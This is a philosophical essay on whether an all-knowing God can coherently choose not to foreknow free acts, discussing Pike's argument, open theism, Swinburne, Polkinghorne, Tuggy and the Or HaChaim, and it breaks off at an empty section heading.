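# Whether an all-knowing agent can coherently choose not to know the future

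## Why anyone would want an all-knowing being not to know

Omniscience is knowledge of every true proposition. Monotheists usually attribute it to God, along with unlimited power and perfect goodness, and Christians have traditionally taken it to cover the future as well as the past and present. Foreknowledge is knowledge of what will happen before it happens. A minority of theologians and philosophers deny that God has complete foreknowledge, and many of them add that God lacks it because of something God decided. Chosen ignorance is ignorance that results from one's own decision.

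Ignorance is an odd thing to attribute to a perfect being, and people usually do it to protect human freedom. If God knew before you were born what you would do this afternoon, and God cannot be wrong, it is hard to see how you could do anything else. The Roman philosopher Boethius raised this worry in the sixth century, in the *Consolation of Philosophy*, Book 5, Prose 3, and added that without freedom nobody would deserve reward or punishment. Open theists, who hold that the future is partly undetermined and so not fully foreknown even by God, care as much about love. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism*, God wants people to return God's love freely, and has therefore made God's knowledge of the future depend on what they do.

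The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition, on which a being is omniscient if and only if it knows every true proposition. This includes knowing which propositions are false, since for every false proposition there is a true proposition that it is false. Some philosophers prefer weaker definitions, including ones based on what a being is able to know.

Infallibility differs from omniscience. A being believes p infallibly when it believes p and it is impossible for it to believe p while p is false. A being might know every truth and still have been capable of error. A being that can never be wrong might also have no belief on some questions, so a God could lack some knowledge without making mistakes. Only an essentially omniscient being, one that could not have failed to be omniscient, is incapable of having either false beliefs or gaps in its knowledge.

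The freedom at stake is libertarian freedom, which is freedom to act or not act that nothing earlier determines. In *On Ockham's Way Out*, Alvin Plantinga says a person does something freely only if they have the power to do it and the power to refrain, and only if no combination of laws and earlier conditions outside their control entails either outcome. Foreknowledge is a much smaller problem for people who ask less of freedom, for instance only that we do what we want without hindrance.

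### Jones mows the lawn

In an old form of the argument, if God foreknows that Jones will mow the lawn, then necessarily Jones will mow it, and what is necessary is not free. Thomas Aquinas found the flaw in this reasoning. It is necessary that *if* God foreknows the mowing, the mowing happens, but it does not follow that the mowing itself is necessary.

The American philosopher Nelson Pike published a version without this flaw in 1965, under the title "Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action". An authorised Polish translation followed: Pike (2008), *Boża wszechwiedza a dobrowolne działanie*. Pike assumes that God exists at every moment of time, that knowing something includes believing it, that God is essentially omniscient, and that this omniscience covers human acts before people do them. Last Saturday, Jones mowed the lawn. In slightly compressed form, the argument then goes:

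1. God existed eighty years before that Saturday and believed, then, that Jones would mow.
2. If God believes something, it follows logically that it is true.
3. Suppose Jones could have left the lawn alone. Then on Saturday Jones had one of three powers: to make God's old belief false, to bring it about that God had never held that belief, or to bring it about that God had not existed eighty years earlier (because whoever held the belief was wrong, and so was not God).
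4. Jones could not make God's belief false. By step 2 that is a contradiction, and nobody has the power to do something contradictory.
5. Jones could not bring it about that someone who held a belief eighty years ago did not hold it then.
6. Jones could not bring it about that someone who existed eighty years ago did not exist then.
7. So Jones could not have left the lawn alone, and did not mow it freely.

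The same reasoning applies to every human act, not just to Jones mowing his lawn. It doesn't depend on what caused Jones to mow, and God's belief need not have caused it. Nor does Pike assume that it was already *true* eighty years ago that Jones would mow, and he doubted that such a statement had a clear sense. The argument depends entirely on a past belief held by someone who cannot be wrong.

That is why ordinary foreknowledge doesn't threaten freedom. Pike imagines Smith, a close friend of Jones, who also believed in advance, on good evidence, that Jones would mow his lawn. Smith was right, so he knew, but Jones could still have stayed indoors, and Smith would then have been mistaken. Pendergraft writes in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion* that Smith's true belief means Jones's ability to do otherwise goes unexercised, while God's belief makes it unexercisable.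 Pike's argument therefore gives a fallible predictor, however good, no reason to avoid predicting.

If God had no belief about what Jones would do, the argument loses step 1, because there is no old belief for Jones to falsify or undo. Pike mentions that a theologian might take this way out by holding that someone can be omniscient without having beliefs about the outcome of human acts before people do them. The repair is attractive because God still cannot err, and nobody has to claim any power over the past.

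Others answer the argument differently. Boethius placed God outside time, so that God sees all of history at once and held no belief *eighty years ago*. Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham reply to step 5 that God's past belief is partly about the future and so is not yet fixed. In the same way, the fact that Caesar died a certain number of years before an article was written is partly about the article. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, denied that if a past belief is fixed, the act that follows from it must be fixed too. He held that God knows what any person would freely do in any circumstances.

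Hunt (2009), in *What Does God Know?*, compares the argument that infallible foreknowledge rules out free action to Zeno's proof that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise: one may be sure that it fails without seeing where. He asks how the mere presence of an infallible onlooker could make even the freest act unfree. He adds that the vast majority of Christian philosophers, past and present, have rejected the argument, though they disagree about which step is faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent work differently, saying that perhaps the most widely accepted response is to grant the argument and deny that omniscience includes knowledge of the future. Hunt's example seems a good reason to suspect the argument, but it doesn't refute it, since Pike never claimed that the onlooker does anything to Jones. Anyone who sides with Ockham or Molina in rejecting the argument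 loses this reason for wanting God not to know the future.

### No truth, no access, or no look

Suppose, then, that God has no belief about whether Jones will mow *next* Saturday. There are three quite different explanations, and Alan Rhoda, a philosopher who defends open theism, has done much of the work of sorting them. Rhoda, in *Open Theism*, distinguishes five ways in which a future can be open:

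- causally, if present causes allow more than one continuation;
- ontically, if no single future already exists;
- alethically, if there is no complete true story of it yet;
- epistemically, if nobody infallibly knows which continuation will come about;
- providentially, if God has not selected one.

All open theists accept causal, epistemic and providential openness. Most accept the other two as well, but some believe there is already a complete true story about what Jones will do and that God does not know all of it. Rhoda (2008), in *Generic open theism and some varieties thereof*, separates the shared core from its variants because critics who defeat one variant often suppose they have defeated them all.

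In naming the positions, Rhoda uses "nescience", an old word for not knowing, and "bivalence", the principle that every proposition is either true or false.

| Why God does not foreknow the mowing | Rhoda's label | Defenders | Does God know every truth? | How God might have chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jones will mow" is neither true nor false yet | Non-bivalentist omniscience | J. R. Lucas, Dale Tuggy | Yes | By making an unforeseeable future |
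| "Jones will mow" and "Jones will not mow" are both false; Jones might and might not | Bivalentist omniscience | Gregory Boyd | Yes | By making an unforeseeable future |
| One of them is true, but nobody can know which | Involuntary nescience | William Hasker, Peter van Inwagen, Richard Swinburne | No | By making an unforeseeable future |
| One of them is true, and God could know which but does not | Voluntary nescience | Dallas Willard | No | By declining to look |

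If there is not yet a truth to know, God misses nothing. Hunt compares this to not knowing the prime numbers between 13 and 17, which is no defect because there are none. But Hunt rejects the view because of how we treat predictions. If I bet that a coin will land heads and it does, you cannot keep my money because nothing about the toss was true when I placed the bet. Open theists can answer that the bet was about how the coin would turn out, and that we settle it afterwards, when there is a truth to settle it by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) raises a subtler difficulty. Suppose God believed in advance that Jones would mow, although this was not yet true, and that God's beliefs can neither be false nor become false. Pike's argument then applies again. Jones's freedom therefore still depends on God not having the belief, and the defender has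 to say that God forms no belief about what is not yet true.

The second explanation is that there is a truth about what Jones will do, but nobody can know it. Knowledge takes more than being right, since a lucky guess can be true. If nothing now fixes what Jones will do, perhaps no belief about it could be better than a guess, let alone infallible. But Rhoda (2013), in *Open Theism and Other Models of Divine Providence*, asks what makes "Jones will mow" true in that case. If nothing in reality gives God access to this truth, nothing in reality seems to make it true either, and the second explanation reduces to the first. Rhoda objects that Hasker and Swinburne don't explain how a maximal knower could be unable to know a truth.

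Willard, an American philosopher who did not accept the label "open theist", supplies the third reason. According to Hunt, Willard's God can foreknow what Jones will choose when facing a serious decision, but knowing it would settle the matter beforehand, so God may leave it unknown until Jones has chosen. By the standard definition this God is not omniscient, even with the power to know. The view also requires that a truth about Jones's choice threaten Jones's freedom once God knows it, but not while nobody does. Rhoda thinks this is impossible, because a single true future already rules out real alternatives, whether or not anyone knows it. If Rhoda is right, God's choosing not to know does nothing to protect Jones's freedom. Pike's argument leaves the requirement possible to meet, because it depends on belief and not on prior truth.

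### Two ways to choose not to know

Willard's God plainly chooses ignorance, but it is less obvious that the God of the other open theists does. On Rhoda's account, God knows everything that God can know, and the choice comes earlier, at creation. God could have had complete foreknowledge by making a world in which causes determine everything, but made a causally open one so that free creatures could help to shape it.

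An all-knowing being could make the future unforeseeable by choosing to create free agents whose acts cannot then be foreknown, or it could decline to look at a truth it has the power to know. Making the future unforeseeable can count as chosen ignorance only if the maker had an alternative. Process theists believe the future is open by metaphysical necessity, so the God they believe in lacks foreknowledge without ever having had a choice about it.

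Boyd holds that the dispute over open theism is primarily about what kind of world God made, and only secondarily about what God knows. Hunt objects that Arminians, Protestants who believe in both free will and full foreknowledge, agree that God made free creatures but think God foreknows what they will do. The objection seems right, and it means that creating Jones free amounts to choosing ignorance only if freedom excludes foreknowledge. Anyone who describes creation as a decision not to know first has to show that it does, by Pike's argument or another.

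The definitions of the two routes don't by themselves show that an agent could coherently take either one. A choice not to know can fail at five points, and each can be used as a test.

1. *It has to leave something out.* A God who declines to look lacks a truth about Saturday. A God who made an open world may lack no truth at all, and what is missing is the foreknowledge that a different world would have allowed. A being that knew everything that settles Jones's decision, and merely refrained from drawing the conclusion, would have left out very little.
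2. *The chooser has to be able to aim it without prior knowledge.* God must pick out Jones's decision as the thing to leave unknown, and must do so under a description such as "whether Jones will mow". "The fact that Jones will mow" gives the answer away.
3. *It needs a reason, and one that outweighs the cost.* Hunt imagines an underground church leader whose arrest the authorities will order next week. A God who foreknows the order can warn the leader now. A God who does not foreknow it cannot give that warning, so whatever the ignorance protects has to be worth such losses.
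4. *It has to last*, at least until Jones acts. Once the world contains free agents, its maker cannot foresee their acts without taking their freedom away. A God who declines to look could look at any moment, and has to go on declining.
5. *Others have to be able to recognise it*, if the point is that they should trust the chooser or feel free in the chooser's company. Questions and apparent surprise are poor evidence. In John's gospel Jesus asks the people who have come to arrest him whom they are looking for, which reads like a request for information, and Hunt points out that the same verse describes him as already knowing everything that was about to happen.

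## How Swinburne, Polkinghorne and open theists have God give up foreknowledge

Richard Swinburne, an Oxford philosopher of religion, first asked in 1977 whether the idea of God makes sense, and revised his answer in 1993 and 2016. Swinburne (1993), in *The Coherence of Theism*, describes God as a person without a body who exists in time, does different things at different times, and has not yet decided everything. This God makes the future unforeseeable by creating free people. But Swinburne thinks full foreknowledge also conflicts with God's own freedom, which God did not choose.

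### Why God cannot foresee God's own choices

Like Pike, Swinburne starts from the point that nothing Jones does on Saturday can change what anybody believed last year. But he thinks that if Jones is free, Jones can still stay indoors and so make false any belief that he would go out. A being with beliefs about every future free act therefore risks being wrong each time anybody acts freely. The beliefs might still all turn out true, but Swinburne says that would be "a very fortunate coincidence", and he doubts that theists want God to be all-knowing by luck.

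Pike had concluded that Jones could not have stayed indoors. Swinburne thinks Jones could have, and that staying in would have made it true that the being who believed he would go out was never God. Swinburne says no theist would want Jones to have that power.

Knowledge also requires evidence, as well as truth. There can be some evidence of what humans will choose, because habits and desires influence their choices. But Swinburne's God is perfectly free, which means that nothing in the past causally influences what God chooses, so nothing in the past could be evidence of it. God's beliefs about God's future choices could match them reliably only if the later choices caused the earlier beliefs, and Swinburne thinks that a cause can't come after its effect. He therefore finds it doubtful that an all-knowing person and free human beings could both exist, and definitely impossible for an all-knowing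 person to be perfectly free.

One reply is that God doesn't need evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher William Alston held that God has no beliefs and is immediately aware of every truth. But if God is aware today of a choice that God will make tomorrow, the awareness presumably depends on the choice, which is backward causation again.

In 1993 Swinburne said only that backward causation was apparently impossible. The 2016 edition tries to prove it, and Swinburne (2017), in *In Defence of Open Theism*, repeats the proof while reviewing a collection of essays by John Martin Fischer, another philosopher who has written at length on Pike. Applied to Jones, it goes roughly like this:

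1. Whatever directly causes an event has to act during the whole of the event, and also at some time when the event isn't happening. A billiard ball is already moving before it starts another one rolling.
2. A strong enough agent, acting beforehand and throughout, could bring about or prevent any event whatever.
3. Suppose that God believed on Friday that Jones would mow, and that the mowing on Saturday caused the belief. On Friday a strong enough agent could still have prevented the mowing.
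4. An event that somebody can still prevent can't yet settle anything else. So the mowing can't have settled what God believed on Friday.
5. The same reasoning rules out any longer chain of causes that runs from Saturday back to Friday.

Swinburne says that to deny step 2 is to embrace fatalism. Step 4 looks weaker. Even if somebody could have prevented the mowing, perhaps nobody did, and a believer in foreknowledge can say that the mowing itself is then enough to cause God's belief. Swinburne could answer that anyone able to prevent the mowing on Friday night, after God had formed the belief, would also be able to undo the belief, and so would have power over the past. He would be right, but the proof was meant to show that nobody has such power, and this answer gives readers little reason to accept that unless they already do.

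Swinburne also considers two ways of keeping full omniscience, one of which is Boethius's timeless God. In 2017 he objects that an agent must act at a particular time to cause something at that time, so a God outside time could neither create the world nor respond to it. Mirus (2010), in *Richard Swinburne and God's Timelessness*, complains that Swinburne hasn't grasped the idea that God creates, and so sees, every moment, much as we see the three dimensions of space. Swinburne's main difficulty, though, is with how such a God acts.

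The alternative is to say that there isn't yet any truth about what free agents will do. Swinburne rejects this for much the same reason as Hunt does. When a prediction comes true, we ordinarily say that it was true when somebody made it. So for Swinburne there are truths about future free acts, and God doesn't know them.

Swinburne had already had to restrict the definition of omniscience for a reason unconnected with freedom. If Jones wakes up in hospital with amnesia, he knows something that he would express as "I am in hospital", but he may not know that Jones is in hospital. Everyone else can know that, but nobody else can have the thought that he has. In 1977 Swinburne denied that there are truths only certain people can know, but by 1993 he had changed his mind. According to Jerome Gellman's 2017 review of *The Coherence of Theism*, the 2016 edition says that God knows, *about* every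 true proposition, that it is true, which lets God know about Jones's thought without having it.

On the 1993 definition, a person who is omniscient at a given time knows the following, so far as that person is able to entertain it:

- every truth about that time and earlier times;
- truths about later times that hold as a matter of logic;
- truths about later times that the person has overriding reason to *make* true.

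On this view, God lacks foreknowledge of far more than Jones's lawn. Swinburne writes of God that "the past is subject to his knowledge, the future to his control". An omnipotent God could change the laws of nature tonight, or abolish the universe, so God doesn't strictly know that the sun will rise tomorrow unless there is overriding reason to let it.

God does know much of what God will do, because a perfectly good being does whatever there is overriding reason to do. God still has a choice when the reasons tie. For example, God might have made either Israel or Moab the chosen people, and perhaps neither choice was better. God also has a choice when there is no best option because every good option has a better one.

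Swinburne calls this the "attenuated" sense of omniscience and thinks the Old Testament already assumes it. Abraham pleads for Sodom, and Moses for the Israelites. God spares Nineveh after its people repent. In the book of Jeremiah, God sends the prophet with a warning and says "it may be they will hearken", which reads most naturally as the remark of someone who doesn't know. Swinburne concedes that most Christian theologians have held a stronger view of omniscience, either saying that God foreknows human acts or following Aquinas in placing God outside time.

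### What God gives up by making people free

Nothing so far has depended on a choice by God. But Swinburne says that if God created human beings with free will, there is a "further limitation" that "results from his own choice", since God did not have to make anyone like Jones.

God loses less by giving up foreknowledge than it sounds. People have limited knowledge and strong habits, and they mostly do what they want unless they see a reason not to. Swinburne thinks this makes it easy for us to predict most human acts, and for God to predict almost all of them. God lacks only infallible knowledge of what people will do. A person who wanted privacy from God would therefore get very little, and the arrangement barely passes the test that a choice not to know should leave something unknown.

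It is unclear what it would mean for a being that can't make mistakes to predict something. If God believed on excellent evidence that Jones would mow, and Jones stayed indoors, God would have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal by the philosopher Mawson that avoids this by having God suspend judgment about what will happen and know only how probable each outcome is. On that view, God might think it 99.99 per cent likely that Jones will mow and still not believe that he will.

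Fischer draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that human beings can know the sun will rise tomorrow on evidence that makes it 99.99 per cent probable, so God can presumably know some future events in the same way. Since God also knows that God is never wrong, God can "bootstrap" from this ordinary knowledge to certainty. Swinburne replies that Pike's argument shows infallible knowledge of *all* such events to be impossible. Fischer hadn't claimed that God knows all of them, so the reply as stated doesn't address his claim. But it is easy to repair, because Pike's argument works just as well for a single free act. If the repaired reply is right, God can be at most nearly certain of what Jones will freely do, however good the evidence is.

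Readers disagree about whether Swinburne thinks God chooses to limit foreknowledge. Fouts (1993), in *Divine Self-Limitation in Swinburne's Doctrine of Omniscience*, reads the 1977 text as saying that God limits God's own knowledge to protect the freedom of both divine and human acts. *Swinburne's Case for God*, a post on the blog Secular Frontier, presents the limit as purely logical, because perfect freedom constrains what anyone, including God, can know about the future.

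Each of them is partly right, because the later texts treat God's acts and ours differently. In 1993 Swinburne says that what God has yet to decide limits God's knowledge, and that God voluntarily limits it further so that some creatures can determine their own destiny. In the passage that Mirus quotes from *Was Jesus God?*, a short book for general readers, Swinburne likewise attributes the limits on what God knows about our future acts to God's own decision to let us have free will. According to the 2017 article, omnipotence *prevents* God from knowing what God will choose, but *allows* God to create people whose choices God will not infallibly know.

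So Swinburne still treated God's lack of foreknowledge of human acts as involving a choice, but not God's lack of foreknowledge of his own acts. This difference is easy to miss because Swinburne often states the two limits together. *Causation, Time, and God's Omniscience* (2017), another of his articles, concludes that a God in time cannot infallibly know what either we or God will freely do, which sounds like a single limit with a single source.

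Swinburne adds in 1993 that God can abandon the voluntary limit at any moment by withdrawing free will from human beings, and he repeats the point in *Was Jesus God?* But withdrawing Jones's freedom would not let God find out what Jones is going to do freely on Saturday, because Jones would no longer do anything freely. God would only have replaced an unforeseeable act with a foreseeable one. God would also still lack complete foreknowledge, because God could intervene in ways that God hasn't yet decided on. God would know only what Jones will do if God doesn't intervene.

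It follows that Swinburne's God gives up foreknowledge only by deciding that there will be free people. Given that there are, God can't know what they will freely do, so God never declines to learn an available truth about what Jones will freely do.

### Giving up what one never had

Fouts thinks Swinburne's position contradicts itself, because a God like this can't be limiting anything. To limit your own knowledge, you must have had more of it, or at least have been able to have more. But a perfectly free God can never have foreknown God's own free acts, so God never had full foreknowledge to give up. God couldn't have gained it by choosing to be unfree, either, because God is free by necessity. God therefore doesn't choose to be ignorant of God's own future acts, just as God doesn't choose to be unable to draw a square circle.

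This objection seems correct when applied to calling *that* ignorance self-limitation. It is weaker against what Swinburne says about human beings, because people can choose to forgo knowledge they never had. A director who leaves a scene to improvisation has never known what the actors will say, but it is fair to say that the director chose not to know, since he could have handed them a script. God could likewise have made a world without free people. God's choice is real as long as that alternative was real, even though there was never a time when God lacked this limit and knew the truth about Jones.

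Fouts could press the point by asking what God would have known in that other world. It would have contained no free acts by Jones, so God would not have known what Jones freely does there either. By creating free people, God loses no knowledge but brings about truths that God doesn't know and that would not otherwise have existed. That is still a limit resulting from God's decision, but "giving up" somewhat overstates this.

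God has more control over foreknowledge of God's own acts than Fouts allows. On the 1993 definition, God foreknows any act that God has overriding reason to perform, and God can create such reasons by making promises. Because a perfectly good being keeps its promises, God knows that God will do whatever God has promised. Swinburne writes in his preface that God does not *normally* "bind the future", which leaves open that God sometimes does. Whenever God could promise to do something but doesn't, God leaves undecided, and so unknown, an act that God could have settled. So although God can't choose to leave nothing undecided, God can choose how much to leave undecided. God doesn't know what these acts will be because God hasn't decided, so there is no information for God to refuse.

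Fouts also worries, in a footnote, that if Swinburne's God acts without any irrational influence, God's acts ought to be quite predictable, at least to God, since God's nature and purposes surely affect what God does. Under the clause about overriding reasons, this is true whenever the reasons favour one choice. God's choice is unforeseeable only when they don't, and in those cases God's good character doesn't help to predict it.

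Swinburne has another reason to care which limits God chose, because his argument in *The Existence of God* that God probably exists rests partly on God being a very simple hypothesis. He thinks that an infinite amount of something such as power is simpler than any particular finite amount. Gwiazda (2009), in *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite*, points out that this doesn't fit with restricted omniscience. On this account, a being is simple in respect of a property only if it has the property to an infinite degree, and a God who doesn't know the future does not have infinite knowledge. Gwiazda says the problem remains even though a perfectly free being with unlimited knowledge is logically impossible.

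Swinburne anticipated the difficulty in a 1988 footnote that Gwiazda quotes. He says that God's other properties make the restricted sense of omniscience "forced upon us", but that all of these properties follow from the single property of almightiness, so God would still be the simplest kind of person there could be. Gwiazda isn't satisfied with counting "as much as logic allows" as simple, because it is easy to invent logical constraints that would limit someone to any chosen level of power.

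Swinburne's footnote seems the better argument, provided that almightiness entails the rest. A simple hypothesis can have untidy consequences, and the limit on God's knowledge doesn't have to be a separate assumption. But then God's simplicity depends on almightiness, and infinite knowledge is no longer part of the argument. The ignorance that comes from creating Jones is not a problem, because it results from something God did, and a God who had created nobody would have been just as simple.

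### Physics and self-emptying

John Polkinghorne, a Cambridge particle physicist who became an Anglican priest, reaches a similar view of God from the natural sciences. He says that in creating a world of "real becoming" God must have accepted a kenosis, or self-emptying, of knowledge as well as of power. Even God doesn't yet know the unformed future, he explains, because "it is not yet there to be known" (quoted in Thomas Jay Oord, *Polkinghorne's Open and Relational Path*).

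The explanation fits badly with the word "kenosis", because no one can empty themselves of something they never had. Polkinghorne's God must give up something else, which Polkinghorne identifies when he writes that the eternal God, in bringing a temporal world into being, "condescended" to engage with the reality of time. God could have remained without a temporal world but, having made one and entered into its time, learns what happens as it happens. Polkinghorne's God therefore chooses to create a temporal world and accepts the ignorance of the future that comes with it.

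Polkinghorne bases his case for an open future on unpredictability. Twentieth-century physicists found unpredictability at the subatomic scale, and chaos theorists found it in everyday things such as the weather. As a realist, Polkinghorne thinks that what we can and can't know is a good guide to how things are, so he infers that the world itself is open.

This is a poor inference for chaos. The equations of chaos theory are deterministic, and we can't predict chaotic systems because tiny errors in measuring their starting state grow very fast. A God who knew the exact starting state would make no such errors. If weather were the only thing in the world that we couldn't predict, God could still forecast it perfectly, and would have to choose not to in order to remain ignorant of the future.

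Quantum physics is more promising, and Arthur Peacocke, a biochemist and Anglican priest, relies on it. Reich (2000), in *The Dialogue Between Religion and Science*, describes a dispute between Peacocke and the theologian John Jefferson Davis. Davis defines omniscience as knowing all that could conceivably be known, and he thinks nothing in quantum physics requires us to give it up. Peacocke borrows Swinburne's definition, on which God knows whatever it is logically possible to know. On the usual understanding of quantum theory, a radioactive atom has some chance of decaying in the next hour, and nothing about its present state determines whether it will. Peacocke concludes that knowing the outcome in advance is logically impossible, and that God limited God's own omniscience by setting up the world to run on such probabilities.

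The two definitions hardly differ, so the dispute must be about what is knowable. Peacocke's argument is incomplete here. If the atom's present state doesn't determine when it will decay, nobody can work out the time of decay from that state. But physics doesn't settle whether anybody could know it in some other way, which is a question about God and time. A defender of timeless knowledge would say that God sees the decay when it happens. To rule this out, Peacocke needs something like Swinburne's argument about backward causation or Polkinghorne's claim that the future isn't there yet.

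Peacocke's God is also ignorant of far more than human freedom would keep Swinburne's God from knowing. Atoms decay constantly, and nobody's freedom depends on God's not knowing when a given atom in a distant star will decay. Peacocke says that God wanted a world with contingency as well as freedom. That may be a good reason to make such a world, but it gives God no reason to want the ignorance that, on Peacocke's account, unavoidably comes with contingency.

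Clark Pinnock, a Canadian Baptist theologian, helped launch open theism among evangelical Protestants in 1994. In his lecture *Open Theism*, Pinnock (2003) describes a God who "voluntarily self-limits" so that people can love God freely. Unlike the God of process theology, this God could control everything but has chosen not to. Pinnock calls God's knowledge "current omniscience", meaning that God knows everything there is to know at present. Even God's own future acts are not yet there to be known, which leaves God free to do something new.

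Pinnock speaks of self-limitation in both power and knowledge, but the two work differently. God could stop terrible things that God doesn't want, but continually refrains from doing so. God does not refrain from knowing things in the same way. Pinnock writes of free human beings that "Creating them limits what God can know", citing Swinburne's chapter on omniscience. He even denies that God's current omniscience is limited, arguing that God knows everything knowable.

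Pinnock quotes a line from the British theologian Keith Ward that sounds more as if God could know the future but refuses to. Ward says that God might seem able to know the future completely, but "renounces such knowledge in order to let finite creativity exist". He then explains, though, that by God's nature God *cannot* have unrestricted knowledge if there is to be a world of free and creative agents. God can therefore choose whether to make such a world, but cannot both make it and foreknow it. Much earlier, the American Methodist Lorenzo McCabe had called this kind of ignorance necessary in the title of his book *Divine Nescience of Future Contingencies a Necessity* (1882).

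Pinnock doesn't think God loses much by lacking foreknowledge. He argues that if God knew exactly what would happen, it would be too late to change it, so complete foreknowledge would be useless for governing the world. This is true of complete foreknowledge, which would include the results of anything God did in response, but not of partial foreknowledge. In Hunt's example, if God foreknew only the order for the church leader's arrest, there would still be time for a warning. Pinnock's argument explains why God wouldn't miss complete foreknowledge, but God might still regret not knowing about the order.

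These writers also differ over whether God could reverse the decision. Swinburne's God can do so at any moment. Reich describes a much more drastic version by Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher writing after Auschwitz. Jonas drew on the kabbalistic idea of *tzimtzum*, God's withdrawal to make room for the world, and imagined a God who entered space and time and kept no power to correct what happened there. Jonas was writing more about power than foreknowledge, but such a God could no longer take away anyone's freedom, and so could not end the ignorance of the future that comes with it.

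### Whether a new definition concedes the point

Swinburne, Peacocke and Pinnock all say that their God is still omniscient. Dale Tuggy, an open theist, thinks that some of his allies aren't entitled to say this. His *Three Roads to Open Theism* (2007) criticizes William Hasker, an American philosopher who has done much of the movement's philosophical work. For Hasker, God is omniscient in that God can't believe anything false and can't fail to know any truth that it is logically possible for God to know at the time. Hasker also accepts that there are now truths about what people will freely do, so the God he calls omniscient is ignorant of infinitely many truths.

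Tuggy compares this to a philosopher who finds that God can't be in certain places and redefines omnipresence as being everywhere except where it is logically impossible for anything to be. We would say that this philosopher no longer believes God is everywhere. Likewise, Tuggy says, Hasker should admit that God isn't all-knowing, and add that nobody could be.

Hasker had defended himself by comparing knowledge with power. If God is essentially good, God can't lie, even though lying is possible, and theists still call God omnipotent. Swinburne also appeals to omnipotence, though less pointedly. He notes that theologians have long understood it as the power to do whatever is logically possible, and asks for the same treatment of knowledge.

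Tuggy replies that the cases differ. The definitions make it plain that lying conflicts with essential goodness, whereas showing that knowing the future conflicts with human freedom takes a long argument, and even a sound one wouldn't give us any sense of *why* they conflict. This reply seems weak. People tried for some two thousand years to trisect every angle with a ruler and compass before Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that it can't be done. Most people can't see why it is impossible, even after being told, but God is no weaker for being unable to do it than for being unable to draw a square circle.

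Tuggy's comparison with omnipresence is harder to answer. If "Jones will mow" is true, then there is a truth God doesn't know, whereas there is no such thing as a square circle for God to have failed to draw. Hasker's example of lying is well chosen, since lying is also something real that God can't do. But the example may only show that God isn't strictly omnipotent either.

Gwiazda's remark about power brings out another weakness in Hasker's wording. A being that by its nature could know nothing except its own name would know everything that it was logically possible for *it* to know, so it would count as omniscient by Hasker's standard. Hasker could fix this by requiring God to know as much as any possible being could. Tuggy is willing to grant that Hasker's God meets this requirement, so they would agree about everything that God knows and disagree only about whether to call him omniscient.

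William Lane Craig, a philosopher who defends foreknowledge, raised a substantive question when he asked Hasker what could make a statement true and yet impossible to know. Rhoda has pressed Hasker and Swinburne on the same point. Whether or not his proof succeeds, Swinburne has an answer. He holds that the truth about Jones depends on what Jones does on Saturday, and that nothing can make that truth available to God on Friday.

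Tuggy himself says that there is no such truth yet. He pictures time as a tree, with a single trunk for the past and many branches for the ways things could still go. The statement "John will have eggs for breakfast on October 12, 2039" is true now if John has eggs that morning on every branch, false if he has them on none, and neither if he has them on only some. In the last case, God is not at fault for not knowing it. God can still know plenty about the future, namely whatever happens on all the branches. Tuggy can therefore keep the ordinary definition, on which an omniscient being knows every truth. But his view departs from how we talk about predictions that come true, which was Swinburne's reason for rejecting it.

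Tuggy's own view makes it harder to say that God gives up knowledge. On Hasker's and Swinburne's views, God creates free people and so brings it about that there are truths God doesn't know. Tuggy says that on his view it is best not to call God's foreknowledge limited. He also points out that God can't have looked over all the complete histories of the world before creation and picked this one, since this world has no complete history yet. God picked a beginning from which many histories could follow. At most, God could have given up the chance to make a different beginning from which only one history could follow.

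## Declining to look at a future that could be seen

Swinburne, Hasker and Tuggy believe that once free people exist, God cannot find out beforehand what they will do. A smaller and more scattered group of writers believes that God could find out tonight, for example, whether Jones will mow on Saturday, but chooses not to.

### The Or HaChaim on God's regret

Chaim ibn Attar was an eighteenth-century Moroccan rabbi whom Jews usually call the Or HaChaim, after the title of his commentary on the Torah. He came to the idea through Genesis 6, where God sees how wicked people have become and regrets having made them. In a midrash, an old rabbinic commentary, a heretic asks how God can grieve over something God must have foreseen. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korcha asks in return whether the heretic was happy when his son was born. He was, although he knew the boy would die one day. On this explanation,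 God foresaw everything and grieved anyway.

The Or HaChaim suggests instead that God hadn't been looking. He starts from the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who held that God's knowledge is identical with God, so we can't understand how God knows our choices while leaving us free to make them. Abraham ben David, a critic of Maimonides, complained that nobody should raise a question he can't answer, and proposed that God knows our choices as an astrologer might, without causing them. The Or HaChaim sides with Maimonides and adds that God can ignore knowledge he already has. In the translation in *Bereishit*, an essay from Yeshivat Har Etzion, a religious college in Israel, God can remain unaffected by such knowledge "as if He does not know it", which no human being can do.

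In the English version of hebrewbible.app's *Комментарий к Берешит 6:5*, a page of commentaries on Genesis 6:5, the Or HaChaim says that when God created human beings, he excluded from his conscious mind every sin they would ever commit. It gives two reasons. The first is that God is good and does not dwell on evil, but the commentator thinks this can't be the whole explanation, since God needs to know how things will turn out. The second is that God wanted to stop the wicked from claiming that they were not to blame because his foreknowledge had programmed them.

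At the end of creation, God looks at everything and finds it very good. The Or HaChaim takes this to mean that God foresaw only the deeds of the righteous. He then asks how God could punish people for sins that God hadn't seen. He answers that in Genesis 6 God chose to look, and regretted having ignored the sins for so long. So God learned of the sins before punishing them, and was never ignorant of good deeds.

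That is a problem for the second reason. If foreknowledge would give the wicked an excuse, it should also deny the righteous credit, since God did foresee their deeds. The Yeshivat Har Etzion essay calls the second reason fundamental, arguing that free choice is possible only without foreknowledge. But then the righteous never chose freely. The Or HaChaim makes more sense if God is only removing an excuse, since nobody needs an excuse for a good deed.

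The Or HaChaim may not have been committed to any of this. Earlier in his comments on the same verse, he explains God's regret as a conflict between God's mercy and justice, and says that God foresaw everything. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *The Question of Foreknowledge and Free Will 3*, also doubts that hiding the information would help, because he thinks its existence alone would rule out free choice. As a charitable reading, he proposes that God prevents the information from existing by making people free. On that reading, the Or HaChaim would be an open theist of Tuggy's kind.

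### As free to know as to act

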